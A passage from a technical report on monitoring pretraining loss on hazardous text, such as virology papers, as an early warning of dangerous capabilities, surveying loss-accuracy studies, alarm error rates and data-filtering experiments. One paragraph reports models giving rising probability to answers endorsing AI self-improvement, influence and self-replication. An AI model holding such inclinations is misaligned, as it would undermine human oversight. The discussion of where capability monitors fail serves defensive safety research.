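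Style is the last of these causes. If reference lists make up 10% of the tokens, and the model gets better at predicting their layout so that the loss on them falls by 0.2 nats, the corpus average falls by 0.02 nats with no gain in virology knowledge. Removing references and page headers helps, as does comparing the result with a control domain from journals with the same layout. A developer could also write pairs of sentences that differ only in one fact and check whether the true version gains probability relative to the false one. Experiments that filter a subject out of the training data give more direct evidence about which tokens reflect knowledge of that subject.

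### Signal and noise in practice

The best measurements of how likelihood compares with accuracy come from Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*. They scored 25 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different collection of text, on 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they defined the signal as the largest gap between any two models, divided by the average score, and the noise as the relative standard deviation over the last few checkpoints of a run. They calculated the signal-to-noise ratio for both the usual score, such as accuracy, and the bits per byte of the correct answer. They also used smaller models to forecast both measures for a 13-billion-parameter model.

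| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |
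| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The gain is largest where small models almost always fail, as on the MATH problems. This is partly because computing a likelihood doesn't involve randomly sampling answers. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, using the probability of the right answer instead of one sampled answer removes two-thirds of the variance.

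These results don't carry over directly to a virology corpus. Heineman and colleagues scored only the correct answers to benchmark questions, and those answers contain far less filler than a scientific paper. Their signal is the spread between models, and models trained on different text differ in style as well as knowledge. A high signal-to-noise ratio therefore guarantees only that the measure ranks models consistently. The forecast errors for bits per byte describe how well one can predict the likelihood of the correct answer, which is easier than predicting whether the model solves the problem.

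A larger reference corpus is not always better. Heineman and colleagues got a higher signal-to-noise ratio from 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects than from the full set. Removing documents whose loss fluctuates between checkpoints could likewise improve a reference corpus, as long as the developer chose which ones to drop before the monitored run began.

Averaging results over neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise further. Wang compared two models on 500 software-repair tasks and found a difference of 1.7 standard errors from single checkpoints and 3.5 after averaging over five. Developers can also average the model's parameters. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes merging the checkpoints from the last 125 to 500 billion tokens of a 25-trillion-token run, which raised average accuracy by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant. The longest window is 2% of the run, so merging would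 delay an alarm only slightly. The developer would need to use one method throughout, because switching mid-run could look like a large excess. In Marin's 8-billion-parameter run, averaged parameters gave a loss about 0.015 bits per byte lower than the latest ones, or 0.04 nats per token at four bytes per token.

### How often an alarm would be right

A small standard error gives the developer confidence that the loss has really changed. To estimate the probability that the model is dangerous, the developer also needs to know how often dangerous models trigger the warning, how often harmless ones do, and how common dangerous models are.

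Imagine 1,000 training runs, 100 of which produce a model with the dangerous capability. An alarm with 90% sensitivity, in the medical sense of the share of true cases it catches, goes off in 90 of those. If it also goes off in 10% of the 900 harmless runs, there are 90 false alarms:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{90}{90 + 90} = 50\%$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs are dangerous, and the alarm correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous runs and 90% of the safe ones. There would be 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so half of all alarms would be false. If only 10 of the runs were dangerous, there would be 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and about 8% of alarms would be true. With 100 dangerous runs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 91% would be true.

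Whether 50% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If the developer only runs tests earlier that it would have run anyway, wasting half of those rounds is a small loss. Pausing training at every alarm would be hard to justify on the same figures. The 10% false-alarm rate also applies to a whole run, so keeping to it over 100 independent checkpoints would require a rate of about 0.1% at each one.

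None of these rates is known for hazardous-domain loss, and they would be hard to estimate from frontier models because there are few training runs. The hundreds of checkpoints within a run share the same data, design and random seed, so they count as little more than one case. Confirmed dangerous models are scarcer still. If a developer had ten and the alarm had flagged nine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 56% to nearly 100%. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points would take about 140 dangerous models. The confirmation is also uncertain, because a capability test can miss an ability that better fine-tuning would have brought out.

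Converting loss into an estimate of capability adds further error. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports 130 training experiments in which predicting benchmark accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting an intermediate quantity such as loss and converting it to accuracy. The two-step method did worse because the errors of the two steps compound. A developer assessing the current checkpoint can measure the loss and only has to convert it, but estimating lead time requires forecasting the loss as well. Going from an exam score to real help with a weapon would require another conversion, for which there is far less data.

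### What a validation study would record

A validation study would compare alarms, under rules fixed in advance, with capability tests on the same checkpoints, across enough independent runs to estimate the error rates. No such study appears to exist for hazardous text. Before training, the researchers would register the reference corpus, the control domain, the value of $b$ and the alarm threshold. They would then record:

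- the loss on every document in both domains at each checkpoint, along with the compute used, the learning rate, the training mixture and whether the parameters were averaged;
- the results of capability tests on a regular schedule, after the same fine-tuning each time, from testers who have not seen the losses;
- the compute at the first alarm and at the first passed test, which gives the lead time (negative if the alarm came late);
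- what simpler alarms would have done, such as one based on training compute alone or on general loss.

Testing checkpoints on a regular schedule matters most, because if the researchers tested only those that set off an alarm, they would never find the dangerous ones it missed, and the measured sensitivity would look perfect. The comparison with simpler alarms matters because all these quantities move together during training. A hazardous-domain alarm might go off whenever compute passes a certain level, and it would then add nothing to a compute threshold.

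To check calibration, the researchers would convert each excess into a probability and see whether, for example, about 30% of the models given a 30% chance go on to pass the test. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a pass counts as one and a failure as zero. If 10% of models pass, always forecasting 10% gives a score of 0.09. A useful monitor therefore has to score lower than 0.09 on runs not used to set it up, preferably from another developer.

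The practical way to get enough cases is to start with harmless subjects. Researchers could treat bridge engineering or tax law as if it were hazardous, choose a level of skill to detect, and repeat this for dozens of subjects. Much of the material is public. Held and colleagues released their 255 models, and Heineman and colleagues released 20 models with one billion parameters each, along with test results for 3,200 intermediate checkpoints. Those 20 differ only in random seed or data order, so they are better for measuring noise than for counting independent successes. Tests on harmless subjects would show whether the method can work and roughly how much lead time it gives. The probabilities estimated from them might not carry over to virology, where published text may leave out the practical know-how that determines whether a model is any help.

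## Studies across many models: does lower loss on a subject mean better performance in it?

Researchers have compared loss with benchmark scores on harmless subjects across dozens or hundreds of models, mostly to make training runs cheaper to plan. Among models trained on the same data, lower loss usually correlates strongly with higher scores. The correlation is weaker among models from different developers, and weaker still for single narrow skills. None of these studies measured loss on hazardous text.

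### Two results from 2024

The loss threshold for exam questions mentioned earlier comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. It describes more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on a single mixture of English and Chinese text. The researchers gave the models 12 tests and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. On each test, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. The Pearson correlation between loss and score was −0.99 for trivia questions and −0.83 for school mathematics in Chinese. A correlation of −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling straight line, and 0 means they show no linear trend.

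Scores on four of the 12 tests (an English exam, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics in both languages) stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. A shared threshold would be useful for monitoring because one number would cover several abilities. However, 28 smaller models, each trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four, so a developer who had only those models could not have known where the threshold was, or that there was one. The figure of 2.2 also comes from one training mixture and one tokeniser, and the paper warns against comparing losses across different corpora.

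Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, used a measure much closer to hazardous-domain loss. They collected text in three fields: web pages for general knowledge, Python code from GitHub, and mathematics papers. Each collection had roughly 100 million characters or more and was recent enough that the models tested were unlikely to have trained on it. They computed the loss per character for 31 public models from many developers and compared it with scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation was about −0.95 in each field. A straight line predicted a model's overall average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

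Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when the text did not match the skill, as when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages or general knowledge scores with loss on code. Smaller mismatches also weakened the correlation, which for MMLU was −0.93 with loss on textbooks and −0.89 with loss on web pages. For school mathematics problems that the models solved by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers tracked scores better than loss on either alone. By analogy, loss on virology review articles might track exam answers well but laboratory troubleshooting poorly.

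The correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters of text, or roughly 750,000 tokens at four characters per token. That is slightly less than the 500-document corpus in the earlier worked example.

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and at first found no clear correlation, partly because some answers were unusable. One model returned 136 empty responses on a single programming benchmark. The researchers therefore briefly trained every model further on up to 4,995 formatted examples, stopping once at least 99% of its answers were usable. They also widened the tests to cover writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages.

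After these changes the correlation was −0.956, but between the loss and the logarithm of the score. If $Q$ is the score and $B$ the loss in bits per character, then

$$\ln Q = a - kB$$

where $a$ and $k$ are constants. Each equal fall in loss then multiplies the score by the same factor. If a fall of 0.05 bits takes a model from 10% to 15%, another fall of that size at a later stage takes a model from 40% to 60%. The relation has to bend before it reaches 100%, but within its range a small fall late in training matters more than the same fall early on. An alarm that treats every 0.02 nats alike would miss this.

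The fit was worse for any single task than for the average of all tasks. Results for code repair scattered most, and the fit was worse for the database language SQL than for Python. Xuyang and colleagues attribute the SQL result to training data that is mostly Python, which leaves models with uneven SQL skills. They conclude that the relation is not yet accurate enough to calculate a score from a loss. Exploit development is a narrower skill than writing SQL, so its results could well scatter more.

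### Subjects that improve at different rates

Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora. Their results can be compared between subjects as well as between models. CommonPile contains openly licensed text, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with machine-written rephrasings of it. Training compute ranged from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, and at each level the researchers varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and data. The largest runs used a millionth of the compute at which *Certified Safe* would require a licence.

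On all three corpora, the other MMLU subjects began behind science and engineering and then caught up:

| Training corpus | Subject group | Gap at $10^{18}$ operations | Gap at $10^{20}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | Humanities | 29% | within 5% |
| CommonPile | Social sciences | 16% | within 5% |
| CommonPile | Miscellaneous, including health | 19% | within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | Humanities | 21% | 12% |
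| DCLM Baseline | Social sciences | 8% | 2% |
| DCLM Baseline | Miscellaneous, including health | 4% | none |
| Nemotron-CC | Humanities | 21% | 4% |
| Nemotron-CC | Social sciences | 9% | none |
| Nemotron-CC | Miscellaneous, including health | 8% | none |

The group that includes health started 19% behind on one corpus and 4% behind on another. So a 10% gap between virology and its control domain would be normal for one developer but unusual for another, even if their models had the same size and training compute.

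In their work on regional varieties of English, Held and colleagues also separated the effects of model size and amount of training text. Larger models changed the gaps in loss between varieties, but training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens lowered all the losses almost in parallel and hardly changed the gaps. A model's size is fixed during a training run, so the ratio of hazardous-domain loss to control-domain loss might also stay nearly constant as long as the data mixture does. The developer could then use the ratio at an early checkpoint as $b$, the expected fall in hazardous-domain loss for each nat that control-domain loss falls. However, this evidence comes from one very small model and from dialects of one language, which have far more in common than virology and plant physiology do.

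Held and colleagues first fitted a curve that predicts loss on MMLU answers from training compute, using the best model at each compute level. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, using their own models and a larger one with 8 billion parameters. The second curve also predicted accuracy for three model families from other developers, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which they had not used in the fitting. This is some of the better evidence that a curve from loss to accuracy can hold for models from different developers. However, MMLU is a broad exam, and the loss was measured on the exam's own answers, which are much closer to the test than a corpus of scientific papers would be.

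The result also depended on how the researchers posed the questions:

- When the model saw lettered options and answered with a letter, accuracy reached 82.0%, but compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss.
- When the model saw no options and the researchers scored the full text of each answer, compute explained 68% of the variation, but accuracy reached only 57.7%.
- When the model saw the options and the researchers scored the letter together with the full text, compute explained 61%, and accuracy reached 81.3%.

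The questions were the same each time. A developer who adds question-and-answer items to a reference corpus would do well to use the last format and keep it unchanged.

Held and colleagues also report results on "AI risk", but these have little bearing on hazardous-domain loss. They used 154 sets of test items that Anthropic had generated with a language model, and measured how much probability each model gave to answers that endorse risky behaviour. With more compute, the models gave more probability to answers in favour of self-improvement, influence and self-replication, while the probability of answers in favour of scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell. These results measure stated inclinations rather than knowledge or ability. A model can give high probability to an AI saying it wants to copy itself without being able to do so, and a model that gives low probability to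 all such statements may still answer many virology questions correctly.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, set out to find what determines the relation between loss on general text and loss on test answers. They retrained models from scratch while changing one ingredient at a time, added public models, and collected more than 6,000 checkpoints. In most cases the relation had the form

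$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{general}} - E_{\text{general}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the two $E$ terms are the losses that would remain however long training went on, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the checkpoints.

Changing the training text shifted this curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from one corpus shifted it slightly. Changing the tokeniser usually made a small difference, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform about equally well on tests.

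Performance here means loss on the right answers. Mamba never scored above chance on a set of hard science questions, yet its loss on those questions followed the formula as well as it did elsewhere. A developer who watched only that loss would have seen steady, predictable improvement even though the model could not answer the questions.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

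They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between models. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on a corpus called RedPajama did better than models trained on another, C4, when both had the same loss on held-out C4 text. When both had the same loss on program code instead, the C4 models did better. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so its models reach a low loss on code easily, and a C4 model has to be stronger in general to match them.

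Some results showed no trend because of which models were tested. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of results showed no trend because all the models had similar losses, while a set with a wider range of losses did show one. This matters for a monitor, which compares checkpoints that differ very little. For example, if loss and score have a correlation of −0.95 across models with a wide range of losses, the correlation drops to about −0.52 when the losses cover only a fifth of that range and the scores scatter just as much around the trend.

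Later papers again report tight relations between loss and performance, each with fixed or nearly fixed training data. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Loss on the right answers, and several similar measures, explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. When the researchers trained on web text alone, accuracy still rose smoothly on general questions but stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

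Their forecasts from compute alone were more accurate than those that first predicted loss and then used it to predict accuracy. On larger models left out of the fitting, the average error was 1.5 percentage points for a simple curve from compute to accuracy and 4.4 to 4.7 points for the two-step method. The two-step curves often fit the smaller models better than some of the direct curves did, so a close fit to smaller models did not guarantee a good forecast for larger ones.

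Hazardous-domain loss may add little when the data and method stay fixed, because compute then predicts ability at least as well and a developer always knows the compute. But compute is a poor guide when training repeats or paraphrases text, because a repeated or paraphrased token teaches the model less than a fresh one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) suggests that loss is still useful in such runs. The researchers trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus. Some models went over the same text dozens of times, and others also trained on machine-written paraphrases of it. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, all the runs fell on one curve.

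Loss can therefore show gains and shortfalls that a count of operations misses. However, the models were small and would almost always fail harder tests such as programming, so Qin and colleagues plotted the loss on the correct answer for those tests instead of accuracy. Their result for the harder tests thus relates one loss to another, as does much of the evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

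The 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, has the same first author as the paper on the 46 tasks. It calls the pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. It assumes the pattern holds while the training data stays the same, but does not test that assumption at scale.

The correspondence between loss and performance is compatible with the finding that most tasks are unpredictable, because models trained on the same data can all follow one curve even if that curve can't be extrapolated. On the exams with a threshold at a loss of 2.2, models trained on that mixture stayed at chance above the threshold and began to improve below it, whatever their size, but nobody could have forecast the jump from the models with higher losses. With different data, both the shape of the curve and the position of the jump can change.

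### A threshold from another developer

Developers train on different data and mostly keep it secret, so the correspondence between loss and performance does not support a single alarm level for all of them, though a regulator or industry body might want one.

The results from Huang and colleagues are the best counterargument. Their 31 models had very different training data, yet the correlations between loss and performance were still about −0.95. Their results probably differ because of the text used to measure loss. Loss on mathematics papers directly reflects how much mathematics a model was trained on, while loss on a general corpus reflects it only weakly. For the same reason, hazardous-domain loss should be a more consistent guide to performance across different developers' models than general loss is.

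The relationship between loss and performance would still transfer imperfectly to hazardous subjects. In the coding comparison, the DeepSeek-Coder models scored well above what their loss predicted, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the developer had trained them on private material resembling the benchmarks. Three Qwen models did the same in mathematics, apparently after training on benchmark questions, and the researchers left them out of the fit. A regulator could not treat such cases as outliers, because the extra ability may be real. A model trained on thousands of worked answers to laboratory problems may become more useful in a laboratory than its loss on virology papers would suggest.

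Suppose one developer's models start to pass a virology test when their hazardous-domain loss reaches 1.90 nats. A second developer uses more training text in question-and-answer form, and its models pass at 2.00. A regulator applies the first developer's figure to both. With the values used earlier, a remaining loss of 1.2 nats and an exponent of 0.05, the compute that takes the second developer's model from 2.00 to 1.90 is

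$$\left(\frac{2.00 - 1.20}{1.90 - 1.20}\right)^{20} \approx 14$$

times what it had already used. The alarm would go off long after the model had passed the test, if it went off at all. With the figures the other way round, the first developer would get its alarm at about a fourteenth of the compute at which its models become capable, and might learn to ignore it.

A company faces the same problem with its own earlier models whenever it changes its training mixture. The results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the company could keep its old threshold after changing the model's size, design or optimiser. If it changed the data, it would have to train some smaller models on the new mixture and recalibrate the threshold, which works only for abilities that small models already have.

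### Why loss and accuracy can part

Even with the same data, a model can improve on one measure and not on the other. As noted earlier, accuracy depends on how the right answer compares with the wrong ones, which loss on the right answer leaves out. In an invented example, a sentence from a biology paper ends with the name of an enzyme, and a test asks the model to complete it:

| What the model has learned | Right enzyme | Best wrong enzyme | Loss (nats) | Result |
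|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of the points below | 1% | 2% | 4.61 | Wrong |
| That the name of an enzyme belongs here | 8% | 16% | 2.53 | Wrong |
| Which of the two enzymes does the job | 2% | 1% | 3.91 | Correct |

The second model has the lowest loss but gets the answer wrong. It has learned the style of such papers, which raises the probability of every enzyme's name, right or wrong. The third model has learned the fact, but its loss is 1.4 nats higher. Most text offers far more opportunities to learn style than facts, so a fall in loss on a corpus of papers may consist largely of better guesses about wording. The pairs of true and false sentences suggested earlier avoid this problem because they compare a right answer directly with a wrong one.

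How closely loss tracks accuracy depends on the test. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) studied models that had been compressed to reduce the computation they need, which damages them to varying degrees. The correlation between perplexity on encyclopedia text and accuracy had a strength of 0.77 on a test in which the model picks the likeliest ending for a passage, but only 0.20 on yes-or-no questions about a text. Xu attributes the variation to the scoring method and to whether the test's designers had picked wrong answers that mislead models. Compressed models differ from partly trained ones, but the range shows that a single figure for the correlation between loss and accuracy can hide large differences between tests.

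### What a correlation leaves open about hazardous skills

Much of this evidence comes from models that already had the ability in question. Huang and colleagues chose only well-trained models because results from weaker ones are too noisy. When Krajewski and colleagues tested their forecasts from compute, they fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance. Both choices are sensible for their purposes, but an early warning has to work before a model rises above chance, and for that period the studies have either flat scores or no data.

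A high correlation may also reflect only general progress. Suppose that, across many models, virology scores have a correlation of −0.95 with loss on virology papers and −0.93 with loss on plant physiology, the control domain, and that the two losses have a correlation of 0.97 with each other. Loss on the control domain alone then explains 86% of the variation in virology scores, and adding loss on virology papers raises this to 90%. The proposed monitor relies on the excess fall, which is the part the control domain cannot predict, and in this example that part adds only four percentage points.

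Huang and colleagues found weaker correlations with mismatched text, which suggests that loss on text from the right field provides some information that loss on other text does not. They did not subtract the loss on a control domain, so the size of that contribution is unknown. Anyone with their loss figures and scores could calculate it for code and mathematics, which would be an easy first test of the idea.

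Loss predicts narrow abilities less well than broad ones. The strongest correlations come from benchmarks that average over hundreds or thousands of questions, and the correlation is already weaker for a single programming language or kind of task. A dangerous ability might depend on a few steps that most virology papers mention briefly or leave out. Loss on those papers could then fall over years of model development without models getting better at those steps, or a model could learn the steps from a handful of documents that barely affect the loss.

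A correlation also cannot show that the same knowledge lowers the loss and makes the model capable. A larger share of biology in the training data could improve both the loss and the ability without either depending on the other. To test this, researchers have to remove a subject from the training data and see whether the loss on it rises and the ability disappears together.

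## Experiments that remove a subject from the training data

A researcher can train two models in the same way but leave one subject out of one model's training text. That subject is the forget domain, and everything the model should still learn is the retain domain. If the filtered model is worse than the other model at predicting forget-domain text and scores lower on tests of that domain, but does equally well on the retain domain, the missing text caused both differences.

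The gap in loss between the two models measures how much the loss on a field depends on text from that field rather than on general progress in predicting English. A hazardous-domain monitor has no second model, so it has to estimate the same quantity from a control domain.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to test filtering as a safeguard against dangerous capabilities but could not train models large enough to have any. They instead used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the subject to remove and biology as a related subject to keep. After a classifier had marked the medical material in a set of educational web pages, they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the pages. In document filtering, they dropped whole pages. In token filtering, they kept the pages and either replaced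 each medical token with a blank (removal) or left it in place but did not train the model to predict it (loss masking).

The researchers measured loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects. They cut unrelated tokens out of these texts so that ordinary English would dilute the result much less. For the largest model, removing tokens from the training data left the loss on PubMed text at the level an unfiltered model would reach with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents left it at the level an unfiltered model would reach with about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

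These multiples correspond to more modest changes in loss. If the removable part of the loss shrinks with compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, a 7,000-fold slowdown means 56% more removable loss and a 30-fold slowdown means 19% more. With 0.8 nats removable, the increases are 0.45 and 0.15 nats, both well above the smallest excess a developer could detect. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to be an extrapolation. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean that even the smallest unfiltered model predicted medical text better than the largest filtered one.

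For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the test results agree with the loss. After some training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on an Indian and an American set of medical exam questions, and filtering did not noticeably harm performance outside medicine and biology. An AI judge also rated the models' free-form answers to common health questions and found that token filtering had cut correctness at least tenfold.

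Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, because some of what a model learns from medical text also helps with biology. Similarly, if a developer monitored virology with a field as close as immunology as the control domain, learning about viruses would lower both losses, and subtracting one from the other would hide part of the signal.

On the Indian exam, models trained with document filtering and with token removal both scored near chance, although their slowdowns differed by a factor of more than 200. Document filtering harmed the free answers much less than token removal did, so loss had correctly ranked two filters that this exam could not distinguish.

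In smaller models, only loss showed the effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that even the unfiltered small models were too weak for the exams to show whether filtering had any effect. Even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the relevant benchmarks when trained on ordinary web pages, so the researchers switched to educational pages. Loss on PubMed text, however, separated filtered from unfiltered models across the range of sizes. This is the best experimental support for using loss as an early warning, although it comes from finished models of different sizes and not from checkpoints of one run.

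Rathi and Radford caution that loss is a somewhat "privileged" measure here, because loss masking acts directly on the prediction of medical tokens. A model might give those tokens low probability because it wasn't trained to predict them, yet still have some medical knowledge, so the researchers added the exams. Simple classifiers they trained on the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as with an unfiltered model. The caution applies less to document filtering, which removes the pages from the training data.

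### Where the extra loss comes from

Average loss can rise because a model predicts a whole subject slightly worse or because it fails badly on a few words. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) checked which had happened in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They used selective gradient masking, in which training on these articles updates only a small reserved set of parameters, and set those parameters to zero after training. For comparison, they trained models without the biology articles, and others without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. At any given loss on general subjects, selective gradient masking produced the highest loss on biology.

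Before measuring, the researchers corrected for each model's overall tendency to favour or avoid particular tokens. Otherwise, a model that had merely become less likely to predict biological words in general would have appeared to have less knowledge than it did. They then plotted the loss on individual tokens in the biology test set. The whole distribution had shifted towards moderately higher losses, with no long tail of extreme ones, so the average reflected a broad reduction in knowledge. They had no test scores to compare with these losses because their models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons. They acknowledge that loss may not reflect performance on tasks.

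A high loss does not always mean that the knowledge is missing. Shilov and colleagues also tried RMU, a form of unlearning (further training intended to erase a subject from a finished model). When they retrained the models on biology, the RMU model returned to the normal biology loss within 50 steps, while the gradient-masked model took 350 and the filtered models took 325 or 350. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, the RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models but needed only a thirteenth as much retraining text as the token-removal model. A high hazardous-domain loss on a finished model is therefore weak evidence of safety. Unlearning normally comes after pretraining, so it would not affect monitoring during the run.

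Shilov and colleagues also expressed loss as an amount of training text. Using children's stories in English and Spanish, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted each model's loss on Spanish against the amount of Spanish it had trained on. They could then use this curve to convert any other model's loss into an equivalent amount of Spanish text. One gradient-masked model had trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish that were not labeled as Spanish, and its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

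A developer could draw the same kind of curve for virology and report that a checkpoint predicts virology papers as well as a model trained on, say, 5 million tokens of them. Most people would find that easier to interpret than a change in nats. The developer would need a new curve for each model size and training mixture. The experiment also suggests that loss responds to small amounts of text, since the loss of ordinary filtered models dropped quickly when the filter missed even a little Spanish.

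### Weapons-related and dual-use subjects

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Anthropic researchers removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained models in pairs, one with the documents that a classifier had flagged and one without them. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance.

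They measured perplexity only on ordinary prose and program code, to check for side effects, and not on weapons-related text. Loss on weapons-related text would have been useful too, because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance on the exam, which left little room for a difference to appear. They did use loss in one of the classifiers they tried. They specialised a copy of a model on harmful documents and flagged any document that the copy predicted much better than the original did. They chose a different classifier in the end, trained on labelled examples.

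In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. They also measured hazardous knowledge with benchmarks, chiefly the biology part of WMDP, and trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half of those questions correctly. They found that filtering left models with little of this knowledge and observed no damage to unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A model could therefore have a high hazardous-domain loss and still help someone who already has the right documents.

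Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured loss on dual-use text but ran no task tests. The text consisted of papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, plus code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each field supplied 0.25% of the training text, and the models had 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The general training text included papers on other subjects, converted from PDF in the same way. A filtered model could still learn from these what a scientific paper looks like, so any extra loss should reflect the subject matter.

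They report the results as a compute ratio. Let $s(L)$ be the training step at which the unfiltered model's loss on a field reached $L$. Then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(L_{\text{filtered}})}{s(L_{\text{unfiltered}})}$$

where both losses in the fraction are final ones. A ratio of 0.6 means that the filtered model predicts the field as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through training.

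In one test, a model with 200 million parameters still reached a ratio of 0.61 on material excluded from its training data. At that size, most of what a model needs to predict a virology paper seems to come from other text. The ratio fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any field mainly by learning general patterns of language, while more of a large model's improvement comes from learning the field itself. If so, hazardous-domain loss is more specific to the hazardous domain in larger models, which matter most. However, a developer who calibrates the monitor on small models would underestimate the signal.

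A ratio of 0.61 is a much smaller effect than a 30-fold slowdown. Part of the difference comes from how the effect was measured, since Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with unfiltered models of other sizes rather than with earlier checkpoints of the same model. The filtering also differed. Roland and colleagues left out collections of specialist papers but do not describe searching the general web pages for virology, so their filtered models may still have been trained on a fair amount of it.

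A small amount of specialist text has a large effect. In a version with 400 million parameters, the researchers labelled only half of the training data, so half of the specialist material escaped the filter. Those roughly 10 million tokens per field were enough to bring the average ratio to 0.85.

Roland and colleagues also measured loss on individual tokens in short sentences defining terms from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Most of the extra loss was on a few specialist words. This is compatible with the broad rise that Shilov and colleagues found. They ruled out a handful of extreme values across a whole test set as the cause, but the rise can still be concentrated in a few words within each sentence, since most of the others are ordinary English. The result from Roland and colleagues supports giving specialist tokens more weight in a reference corpus.

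### Loss and function in protein models

The most detailed comparison of loss with performance comes from models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict them much as a text model predicts words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models predict hidden amino acids instead of the next one, but the loss is defined the same way.

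The researchers removed viral proteins in four nested steps. The narrowest exclusion covered virus families that infect humans, 0.11% of the sequences. The wider ones covered all virus families that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms (0.26%), then all viruses (0.88%), and finally all viruses plus similar proteins from other organisms (4.8%). At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and models with the two widest exclusions.

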